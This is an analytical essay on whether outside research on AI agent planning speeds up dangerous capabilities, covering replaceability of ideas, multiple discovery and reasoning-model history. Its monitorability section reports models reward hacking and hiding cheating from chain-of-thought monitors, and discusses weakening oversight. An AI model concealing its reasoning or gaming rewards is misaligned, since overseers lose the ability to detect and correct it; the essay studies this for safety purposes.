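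Developers would have to give up a lot to replace their agents with this design, because it forbids rewarding the predictor for results in the world, which is how companies such as OpenAI train their agents. Using the predictor as a guardrail is easier, because a company could add it without retraining its agent. An ordinary agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause a specified harm, and a scaffold blocks the action if the risk is too high.

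The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a similar idea with £59 million in its Safeguarded AI programme. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical world model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. An AI must then prove that its plan is safe according to the model, and a simple program checks the proof. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, so much of the effort goes into building one.

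Both projects depend on developers adopting outside work, so their supporters can't consistently assume that outside planning methods have no effect. They could still argue that the effect is good on balance, but their world models, like others, could also make agents more capable. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the design as a current research direction. If a developer used the world model without the restrictions, LawZero would have contributed to the kind of agent it warns about.

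### Recognising a pivotal idea in advance

Human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting are examples chosen in hindsight, after both had proved important. For each of them, researchers published many methods that are now forgotten. EfficientZero, an academic planning method that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, looked like a breakthrough in 2021, but people still disagree about whether it affected frontier AI development.

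Inventors aren't much better than outsiders at predicting how their ideas will turn out. In mid-2017, Christiano and a colleague tried human feedback on an early language model, and the result did not look promising enough to scale up. He later expected more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Habryka recalls, though he is unsure of his memory, that Christiano once thought human feedback was unlikely to matter much commercially, because companies would already have been working on it if it did.

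In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, who co-wrote the Nature study, said funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, unconnected projects, since most will fail. A funder with a hundred grants can spread the risk this way, but a researcher with one planning method can't, and has to judge that method by how such work usually turns out. The expected effect is therefore small, with a slight chance of a very large one.

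Hindsight also makes it easy to give one idea too much credit. Christiano complained that if human feedback got so much credit for the boom in AI investment, then the transformer, the founding of OpenAI and Microsoft's investment deserved as much, and the total would far exceed the boom. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects needn't add up to 100%. If two founders start a company and neither would have done so alone, each is responsible for all of it. Similarly, if a planning method works only with a strong model, the company that trained the model and the group that published the method can both be necessary. It is then fair to call the method pivotal, but that doesn't mean the company contributed less.

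### Waiting until someone else publishes

Some safety researchers keep an idea private when they can't judge its importance. If the idea is wrong, the world loses nothing by their silence. If it is right and necessary for very capable AI, someone else will eventually publish it, and they can then discuss it freely. Their silence makes little difference if a rival would have published the idea within a month, but a large one if nobody else would have found it for ten years. Researchers can follow this policy without knowing how soon others would find the idea.

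Keeping an idea private for longer has the advantage of delaying developers more, but it also delays safety researchers. Whether silence is worthwhile depends on whether a month's delay matters more for developers or for safety research, and the idea's replaceability doesn't settle that. The delay for developers probably matters more for a method that mainly makes agents finish more tasks, but the delay for safety research could easily matter more for a way of catching destructive actions before an agent takes them.

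A doctoral student who withholds a discovery and loses credit for it loses roughly as much whether a rival publishes after one month or five years. When an idea is nearly inevitable, the student gives up that credit for almost no delay, so withholding makes most sense for ideas that seem unlikely to occur to anyone else. But the researcher's own judgement is least reliable for those ideas, because most strange ideas are wrong and nobody else is testing them.

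The policy can also fail because developers keep secrets. Suppose a developer finds the same planning method in July and never publishes it. The silent researcher keeps waiting for a paper while the developer's agents use the method and outside safety researchers don't know about it. A better rule would be to speak up once there is good evidence that developers have the method, such as a product that clearly depends on it, even if they haven't published it.

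## The case that an early speedup is partly paid back

In a mid-2023 post about sharing information on language-model agents, Christiano thought that outside work might make agents better sooner but slow later progress by using up easy improvements. He was questioning an assumption that people on both sides of the replaceability debate usually make, that the time lost when a method brings capable agents closer is never regained. He estimated that speeding up agents by a day does about as much good as harm.

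He wanted ARC Evals, an evaluation team that later became METR, to publish the tasks and results from its tests of how capable and dangerous language-model agents were, even if they revealed small improvements in how to build agents. That is narrower than publishing planning methods, but his argument about lost and regained time applies to any work that makes agents better.

### How easy improvements pile up

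In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. Christiano considered a case where they invested only millions in the scaffolds that turn models into agents, and where scaffolds mattered a lot for performance. The overhang, or unused capability, would then grow as long as models improved faster than their scaffolds.

Overhang is risky because developers can use it up quickly. Christiano compared neglected agents to "dry tinder". Once agents look profitable, companies put many engineers to work on them, and the engineers soon find the easy improvements nobody had looked for. Agents then become much more capable in a short time, and by then the underlying models are already powerful.

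When an outside group publishes one of these improvements early, agents get better now, but developers have one fewer improvement left to find during the later rush. Suppose that without the group's paper, agents would become commercially useful on day 100 and dangerous on day 300. With the paper, they become useful on day 99 and dangerous on day 299.5. The later work takes half a day longer because developers are already using an improvement that would have contributed to it, and they have to find harder ones instead. The world loses a day before useful agents exist and gains half a day between useful agents and dangerous ones, so the repayment is 0.5.

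That was Christiano's best guess, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. Even at 0.9, the later slowdown would not fully offset a one-day speedup, and dangerous agents would arrive a tenth of a day earlier than they would have without the paper.

An early speedup can't be partly offset later for every kind of progress. If everything in AI moved forward by a day, dangerous agents would arrive exactly one day earlier, so the average offset must be zero. Christiano expected a positive offset in neglected areas, where investment can still grow easily, and a negative offset in areas that already receive a lot of investment, where a day gained now would make dangerous agents arrive more than a day earlier. He guessed that the offset was positive for software and well below zero for computing hardware.

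By this rule, the later slowdown that partly offsets an early speedup from planning research has probably shrunk since 2023. Agents were neglected then, but they are now central to what frontier developers sell, and Google has a strike team working on them. Developers have less investment still to add relative to what they already spend, and fewer easy improvements remain.

### What a later day is worth

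Losing a day to get half a day back is a bad trade unless the later time is more valuable. Christiano thought it was, because he expected many more people to work on safety once the danger was obvious, and they would be able to study failures in systems that closely resembled the dangerous ones. He guessed that a day with very powerful AI would be worth about twice as much for technical safety work as a day in 2023. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already far better than two days a few years earlier, because governments respond to what AI can do, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

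The net value of a one-day speedup, measured in present days, is *r* × *w* − 1, where *r* is the repayment and *w* is the value of a later day relative to a day now. Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. With *w* still at 2, the speedup does harm if the repayment is 0.2 (−0.6) and good if it is 0.8 (+0.6).

| Repayment | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
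| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +2.2 |

Both of Christiano's numbers are guesses, and his plausible range for repayment is wide enough by itself that the result could be clearly harmful or clearly beneficial. He had used the same figures a few months earlier, in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, and concluded that faster AI progress in general had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3. He was more positive about agents because he also thought scaffolds made AI safer, and he tentatively guessed that improving their design was good on balance.

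Even so, he wrote that he would "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined them would achieve very little. He worried less about side effects because he expected an early speedup to be partly offset later, but that is not a reason to cause them on purpose.

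### Why the time might not come back

An impressive agent attracts investors and researchers, who then speed up the rest of AI. Christiano accepted this but argued that early investment makes later growth harder. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year. To grow again, they have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and after that for TSMC to build new factories. This is a good argument if the factories would open on the same date with or without the early investment. But investors who become excited about agents a year early may also pay for factories a year early, and then the later slowdown would cancel much less of the early speedup.

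A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied to Christiano with some data. If large advances use up easy improvements, progress should slow down after them. The group had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies, and a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which suggests that almost none of an early speedup is lost later. The work was unpublished, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. It also covered technologies that were still improving steadily, so it provides little evidence about fields that are running out of ideas. The data are weak evidence against Christiano's figure, which was a guess, and the researcher still thought Christiano was probably right.

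Another commenter pointed out that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have used it up later, and if doing it early causes no further progress. If a button made half of all the remaining AI research happen instantly and then stopped research for as long as that half would have taken, very capable AI would arrive on the same date, and safety researchers would have had much longer to study something close to it. But if using up an overhang were the only step left before very capable AI, doing so would bring that AI immediately, leaving no later period in which to recover the time.

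Developers might also never have used the improvement. Christiano conceded that they sometimes skip an obvious technique and go straight to a more sophisticated one. Suppose they would have skipped a particular scaffold because end-to-end training was about to replace it. Publishing the scaffold makes agents useful a day earlier, but dangerous agents still arrive on day 300 because their date depends on the training. The early gain disappears entirely because the method is obsolete, not because easy improvements have run out. However, any money or training data the scaffold brought in while people were using it could still move the date of dangerous agents.

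Extra time near the end also helps less if nobody is ready to use it. One critic of leaving safety work until late objected that the plan depends on guessing which obstacles will come up and in what order, in both safety and capabilities. Research that needs several years of groundwork, for example, gains little from an extra week at the end.

The difference in value between present and later days has probably narrowed too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models can now operate computers, collaborate with one another and carry out research projects. Safety researchers can therefore already study many of the systems that Christiano was waiting for in 2023. If a later day is now worth 1.5 present days and repayment has fallen to 0.2 (both figures are illustrative), a one-day speedup has a net value of −0.7 present days. Someone who expects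 AI to become far more dangerous within a few years could still value a later day at two or more present days, but with a repayment of 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five present days for the speedup to break even.

### Readable scaffolds or trained agents

Christiano also argued that scaffolded agents are an unusually safe kind of AI. He had in mind programs such as AutoGPT, a 2023 scaffold that gave a language model a goal and had it choose one step after another. At each step, the model picks an action that a person would consider a sensible way to pursue the goal. He thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid steps that people would find unacceptable. The steps are also in plain language, so an overseer can see what the agent is doing and intervene.

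Better scaffolds would also let developers reach a given level of capability with weaker models. Christiano thought this made deception less likely. He expected that the more complex the system developers train end to end, the greater the danger that it only pretends to share their aims. If he was right, an outside group that improves scaffolds makes AI safer at each level of capability, even if it also makes that level arrive earlier.

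Habryka disagreed in the comments, saying that AutoGPT didn't work and that he knew of almost no task where splitting the work among several calls to a model beat a single well-written prompt. Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by writing code and did worse when parts of its scaffold were removed. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that outsiders had to build elaborate scaffolds because they couldn't retrain the best models. He thought OpenAI would probably solve the same problem with reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

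He predicted that developers would train agents end to end in complicated environments, that this would greatly improve performance, and that models would do more of their planning internally, where nobody could read it. He considered this one of the least safe ways to build AI. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked. He also expected written reasoning to become more important, and even agents trained end to end to keep using steps that people could at least superficially understand.

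### How developers built agents after 2023

Habryka was right about training, which OpenAI was already working on that summer. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project, RLSlow, produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training one about four months later. By July 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases.

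*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe. Developers fine-tune a model on long worked examples and then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. A coding agent, for example, earns a reward if its fix passes the tests, even if a person would have disapproved of how it wrote the fix. Christiano had hoped for nearly the opposite, a method in which an overseer judges each proposed action and the action's consequences don't affect the reward. He admitted there was a good chance it couldn't compete. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes recent advances in reasoning models mainly to training with verifiable rewards, so "marginal" was a serious underestimate.

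Christiano was more accurate about written reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits chains of thought with most of the past two years' advances in reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of thinking in one step, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. An agent trained end to end therefore still does much of its planning in text that people can read. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that a monitor that can read the chain of thought outperforms one that sees only actions.

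Some scaffolding is also still in use. Christiano gave a 50% chance that splitting tasks among separate model calls would help about as much as chain of thought does. The top setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 uses four subagents, but Raschka expected it to finish faster than the setting below it and score about the same. Meanwhile, outside groups' bug-fixing scaffolds, such as mini-swe-agent, have become much simpler.

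Readable reasoning is now becoming less reliable, as Habryka expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs, a model's ability to reason without writing anything down and its ability to control what its chain of thought reveals. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the chain of thought. Both signs are imperfect measures, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The trend wasn't obvious in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that more training after the initial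 stage made them worse at it.

The language itself can also drift into unusual or apparently meaningless text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that training with verifiable rewards sets no limit on this drift, and that limiting the drift also limits the model's expected reward. In experiments, drift appeared when a model was learning something that nobody could have drawn out of the original model. This fits Christiano's picture in one respect. Training that only uses up an overhang tends to leave the reasoning readable, and the drift starts when training creates new abilities.

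Developers' choices also affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in its chain of thought. Hashim describes a report that OpenAI's Astra model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which lets it think more before it has to write anything down. Pachocki replied that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it probably still writes down much of its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a small Google experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. When training put pressure on the chain of thought, the share of cheating that the model didn't mention there rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so developers can avoid at least this cause of hidden reasoning.

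Labs may also be able to restore some of the monitorability they have lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It helped in all three deliberately damaged models they tried. But monitorability is still declining overall. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

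Christiano's argument that scaffolds are safer therefore covers less of today's planning research than it did in 2023. It applies well to SWE-Search, which keeps each state, score and explanation where a person can inspect it, but only while developers run such a scaffold. It applies less clearly to ANTE, whose agent makes forecasts that people can read, because reinforcement learning shapes those forecasts and the planning that goes with them. If a developer uses a scaffold's recorded runs to train a model to plan, the model may keep the capability without the scaffold's readable structure. After Habryka's objections, Christiano revised his post to say that he meant better scaffolding, not better end-to-end training, so an outside group that publishes a new training method can't rely on his argument.

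## How soon someone else finds the same idea

If most of an early speedup lasts, the effect of a planning paper depends mainly on how much sooner it appears than someone else would have found the same idea. People who think outside work is replaceable expect someone else to find a good method within weeks or months, while people who expect pivotal ideas from small groups think some methods would otherwise take years to find. Research on multiple discovery is relevant, but most of it comes from other sciences, and it rarely measures the delay.

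### Counting discoveries that happened twice

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. In his view, shared knowledge grows until a discovery becomes possible, several people start working towards it, and the discovery gets made regardless of who is first. He thought even discoveries with a single known author were multiples in principle, because rivals often drop a project once someone else publishes the result. Merton had 264 cases of multiple discovery. The psychologist Dean Simonton later spent a decade collecting 1,434 by hand.

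Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common multiple discovery is, because they include only coincidences that somebody noticed. There is no comparable list of ideas that only one person was close to finding.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched for multiples automatically using the disruption index from the debate about small teams. A paper scores high on this index when later researchers cite it but not its references. Li and colleagues show that the score depends mostly on the paper's most-cited reference, which on average receives about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. A high score therefore means, roughly, that the paper replaced that reference. Among the top 2% of papers by score, the paper and its most-cited reference were in the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. Li and colleagues therefore count two disruptive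 papers that share a most-cited reference as two solutions to the same problem.

Li and colleagues applied this method to 12,564 journal papers published between 1900 and 2020, each with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. One example is the structure of DNA. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick's double helix replaced an incorrect triple helix that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same triple helix that year. Li and colleagues conclude that separate teams make the same breakthroughs, and that science would have advanced without Watson and Crick.

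They also found that multiples are very unevenly distributed. In the simplest model, discoverers arrive independently and at the same average rate for every idea. If an idea attracts an average of 1.5 other discoverers within some period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. But in the actual counts, as in Merton's and Simonton's lists, a few problems attracted many discoverers. If half of all ideas attract an average of 2.9 others and half attract only 0.1, the overall average is still 1.5, but the chance that someone else finds a randomly chosen idea falls to 52%. It is 94% for the popular ideas and 10% for the neglected ones. Planning for agents is a popular topic, so most of its ideas probably belong to the first group, but an average for all of science is a poor guide to whether someone else will soon find a particular method.

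The study can't show how long the next discovery would have taken, because it counts two papers as a multiple however many years separate them. In another of its examples, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks replaced work that Stanley Milgram had published in the 1960s. If someone else's paper had replaced Milgram's work in 1975, it and the 1998 paper would have counted as a multiple despite the 23-year gap. Sharing a reference also doesn't make two discoveries independent. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's unpublished X-ray data, so the DNA papers don't show what either pair would have done without the other.

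The method also doesn't show whether or when someone else would have made a discovery that has only one known author. The citations would look the same whether another team had been a month from publishing and gave up or nobody else would have tried for thirty years. Li and colleagues themselves say that funding and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, and an estimate of lead time depends on that timing.

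*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) points out that the disruption index can also miss the clearest simultaneous discoveries. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout proposed an explanation of why particles have mass. Peter Higgs proposed one at about the same time and cited their paper. Physicists then usually cited both papers, which counts in the index as a sign that Higgs had merely extended earlier work. Higgs's one citation of Englert and Brout lowered his score from 0.28 to −0.27, below the 0.2 that Li and colleagues required.

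### Races to solve the same protein

Records from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, come much closer to showing how soon a second team finds the same result. Before publishing, they must upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which records the date but keeps the structure secret until the paper appears. If a second team uploads a structure of the same protein before the first team's becomes public, the second team must have finished the work on its own.

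Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between teams working on the same molecular structure from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded an almost identical one a week later. The first structure became public on 19 June and the second on 21 August, so without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about nine weeks later.

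On average, the losing team's structure came out 0.36 years (a little over four months) after the winner's. This is a good estimate of the lead time in races where both teams had finished. The lead can't be much longer than a year in any of these races, because the databank releases every structure a year after upload even if no paper has appeared.

When the losing team had collected its data but not yet uploaded a structure, the gap was 2.13 years. That figure probably overstates the lead time, because these teams changed their plans after they saw the winner's paper. They added structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used a technique that starts from a known similar structure. Without the winner, many would presumably have published a simpler paper sooner. An AI company might likewise respond to a planning paper by dropping its own half-finished version and building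 on the published one. The date of its next product would then be poor evidence of when it would have finished alone.

The other 95% of projects may also have been replaceable. A race appears in these data only if a rival had nearly finished, so a team that would have started the following year isn't counted.

Scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely another team was to beat them between submission and publication. Their average answer was 27%, but the rate in the databank was about 3%. AI researchers may be better judges, but this gap is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure a rival is about to publish the same planning method.

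Competition can also make researchers finish sooner. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and did worse work. Removing one competitor from the second timeline might therefore slow the others slightly, making the lead time longer than the observed gap.

Exact duplicates should be rarer in planning research than in structural biology, where everyone knows what the problem is and a protein has one correct structure. Planning researchers share goals, such as a higher score on SWE-bench Verified, but there are many ways to reach them. However, a frontier developer doesn't need an exact duplicate. If tree search and a better training environment would each make its agent 5% more reliable, either can replace the other, and the lead time ends when the developer has one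 of them. A search for matching papers would miss this kind of replacement.

### Few twins among AI papers

AI has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adapted a method that Kim and colleagues had used in physics. The method represents each paper by the later work that builds on it and looks for pairs of papers from the same year that led to similar work. Huang applied it to 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

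The first pass produced 483,809 pairs. Removing pairs with an author in common left 482,850, and requiring both papers to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers left 334. Both papers had a recognisable topic in 162 of these, but only four pairs were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics.

He offers three explanations. AI researchers post papers online months before a conference, so a group that might have made the same discovery reads the first paper and cites it. Research topics also change every two or three years, which leaves time for one paper to become the standard reference. And some papers look alike only because they use the same benchmark.

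If the first explanation is right, a highly replaceable field could produce only four pairs out of 162, because rivals see the first paper early enough to change course. The number could also be low because few groups were working on the same idea. The data don't distinguish between these possibilities, so they are weak evidence for either side.

The method may also be missing most cases. The citation step removed nearly all the pairs, because the study counts only citations between ICLR papers, and most papers have few of those. A further check rejects any pair in which one paper cites the other. This would exclude the physics papers from the two teams that announced the J/ψ particle on the same day in 1974, since those papers cite each other. Only one same-topic pair passed this check, and it looks like a mistake, because one paper is about learning which measurements decide whether an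 object will fit somewhere and the other is a benchmark for robot hands that have to work safely.

The comparison with physics is loose too. Kim and colleagues read 80 highly cited papers from their most similar pairs and judged that 64 were simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of those, the same authors had spread one result over several papers, which leaves 34 independent ones. Kim and colleagues also chose the papers because the pairs looked like duplicates, so these numbers don't show how common duplicates are in physics as a whole.

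### Three tree searches in one month

Such a study can miss even the best-known planning methods for language models. In May 2023, three groups posted papers on having a language model search through a tree of possible reasoning steps. None would be in Huang's data, because two appeared at other conferences and the third stayed a preprint.

Jieyi Long's *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (2023) was posted first. It solves Sudoku puzzles using a checker that tests each partial solution and a controller that decides when to go back. *Tree of Thoughts*, by Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), presented almost the same idea under almost the same name later the same month. It was tested on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, as in (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model proposes several first steps, rates each as sure, maybe or impossible, and continues from the best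 five. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single chain of thought.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) followed before the end of May. In its method, RAP, the language model proposes actions and also serves as a world model, predicting the situation that would result from each action. A search algorithm uses many of these predictions to decide which line of reasoning to explore next. Yao and colleagues describe RAP as concurrent work but do not cite Long. They also discuss another 2023 method that searches a tree and uses the model to score the branches.

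Tree search was an old idea. Yao and colleagues trace theirs to work that Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s. But language models had improved. When Yao and colleagues ran the same search with GPT-3.5, it solved only 19% of the puzzles. Outsiders had been able to use GPT-4 for only about two months, since its release in March 2023. GPT-4's release can't be the whole explanation, because RAP also worked with LLaMA, a weaker model that Meta had released to researchers in February. Still, strong models had only just become widely available, and several groups quickly took the obvious next step of combining them with search.

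If any one of these papers had not been published, the basic idea would have appeared at most a few weeks later. Removing all of them would have caused a longer delay, but when three groups find the same idea within a month, a fourth will probably find it soon. *Tree of Thoughts* also had seven authors, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one frontier developer would have had the idea even if no university had published it.

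This is good evidence for the replaceability argument, but it comes from cases that are easy to find because the papers resemble one another. A planning method that only one group was working on in May 2023 wouldn't be among these cases.

An idea can be found quickly without being important. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, tree search raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90%, and on a set of common-sense questions from 82% to 83%. Tree search also needed many more calls to the model, so companies had little reason to add it to products that mostly handled ordinary questions. Yao and colleagues suggested that developers might instead train models to deliberate in this way. By October 2023, *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) had explored how a model could carry out the search itself, without an outside program directing it.

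### Chain of thought before the famous paper

Chain-of-thought prompting was even easier to find. Christiano says that it appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in June 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. This is one person's recollection, but he was at OpenAI at the time. If he is right, the AI Dungeon players who knew the technique early didn't keep it from OpenAI by staying silent, because OpenAI already had the idea.

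Google's well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting came out only in January 2022, shortly after a paper on training models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". If the technique was easy to find, it is odd that it took so long to become standard.

Christiano's explanation is that few people had access to GPT-3 and that the technique didn't yet work very well. In the 2022 paper, writing out the steps helped only very large models, which supports the second part. Someone who tried it on a few puzzles in 2020 might reasonably have seen it as a curiosity. In its final version, though, the technique raised the score of PaLM, then Google's largest model, from 18% to 57% on GSM8K.

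An outside group could therefore have published the idea in August 2020 and changed very little. To get developers to act, it would have needed a strong enough model and careful tests showing large gains. If it had managed that by early 2021, the lead time could have been close to a year, even though OpenAI had known the basic trick all along.

Christiano, however, thinks such general tricks matter less than the unglamorous work of making a product reliable in a particular field, so he doubts that it matters much who finds them. He may be right about the prompt, which anyone can type in a minute, but his view is less convincing for what followed, when developers trained models to reason in this way.

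### Knowing that something works

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid most of the chain of thought from users and did not publish its full training method. But it did disclose that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that the model's accuracy kept rising with more training and more computing time per answer.

DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5. Both companies relied on reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The same-day releases are weak evidence of independent discovery, because both companies already knew that OpenAI had succeeded. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer chains of thought.

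That knowledge can save a lot of time even if the method stays secret. Suppose a company has ten promising research directions, each of which takes a month to test, and only one of them works. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 months on average. If a rival's product shows which direction works, the company needs only one month, which saves it 4.5 months on average.

OpenAI's own history suggests that seeing o1 did save competitors time. OpenAI got its first convincing results in mid-2023, according to Pachocki, and for more than a year no competitor released a comparable model. After o1 came out, competitors took between ten weeks and four months to release one. Part of the difference must have other causes, because OpenAI also needed that year to turn early results into a product, and its rivals' base models were improving all the time. DeepSeek had already published the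 reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, so it might have built R1 without o1. Its four months are best understood as the time it took to follow a successful example, which is shorter than the time it would take to make the discovery alone.

The two Chinese releases show that the followers could replace one another. Without DeepSeek, Moonshot would still have shown that the approach could be reproduced. However, DeepSeek also released its model's weights, which made R1 far more useful to other researchers.

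Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot ended up using the explicit tree search of the 2023 papers, which several groups had found within a month. DeepSeek's researchers tried a version of it and couldn't make it work at scale, partly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of chess. Moonshot's researchers reported that they had done without it. A year and a half after the 2023 papers, both companies found that they could get strong reasoning from a simpler method.

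### Finding, recognising and adopting

Before a planning method affects a frontier model, someone has to find it, someone at the company has to recognise that it is worth pursuing, and engineers have to adopt it, which may require months of training runs. Studies of multiple discovery measure only how often people find the same thing, but the lead time depends on all three steps, and publication can shorten any of them.

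Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer tries a new search method in March, gets a mediocre result and moves on. Without outside work, the company would return to the idea in September and have it running in its agents by December. Instead, a university group publishes convincing tests in April, and the company starts work at once and has the method running in July. The lead time is five months, although the company found the method first.

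A paper that describes the same idea without convincing tests might not change the company's schedule. Even an excellent paper might not change it if the method needs a much better model than anyone has, or if nobody at the company reads the paper. In those cases, the lead time is zero even if no one else would have thought of the idea for ten years.

The steps don't always happen in this order. Christiano points out that AutoGPT and LangChain, a popular toolkit for building scaffolds, caught on before they really worked. Thousands of people adopted such agents before anyone had shown they were useful, and several groups built similar ones independently. A frontier developer watching this in 2023 would have learned that customers wanted agents, which may have influenced its plans more than any detail of the code.

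Claims that a developer "already had" a method need checking, because they could mean that one engineer had written the idea down, that a funded project had produced good results, or that the method was already part of the current model. A published paper can still save the developer months in the first case, and is least likely to help in the last.

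## Whether ideas from small budgets matter at the frontier

A planning method with a long lead time can still fail to bring capable AI any closer, because frontier models may gain little from it. Sceptics of outside research argue that frontier progress comes mostly from very large training runs, so an idea that a university tested on a few chips hardly matters. Others reply that those runs depend on methods that were cheap to invent. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

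### Cheap ideas inside large models

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett traced 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate how many calculations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

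About half of the 36 innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. About half also took no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took almost none, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed hundreds of chips, because their purpose is to spread one training run across many machines.

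Barnett's appendix attributes seven of the 36 innovations to academia. One is FlashAttention, which speeds up a central operation in language models by moving less data inside the chip. Another is byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces that both models use. Its inventors at the University of Edinburgh had less than a fortieth of the computing power of one H100. Six of the seven academic innovations took less computation than training GPT-2, but companies produced most of the innovations that took so little.

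The count of seven outside contributions may be too low, because "industry" in the appendix includes companies that have never trained a frontier model. For example, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both keep track of word order with a technique from Zhuiyi Technology, a small Chinese company. Barnett also points out that developers tend to cite themselves. Five of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

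The compute estimates are probably too low as well, because they cover only the experiments in each published paper and leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Barnett also left out closed models, whose developers may depend on inventions that took more compute, and all training after pretraining, which is when developers train agents to plan.

Innovations are also getting more expensive. Among those that took a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year and the power of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The fact that cheap ideas mattered in the models of 2024 is therefore weaker evidence that they matter in the models of 2026.

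### The two changes that saved the most compute

Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much compute particular improvements saved. They trained small language models with and without each one and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute by less than half.

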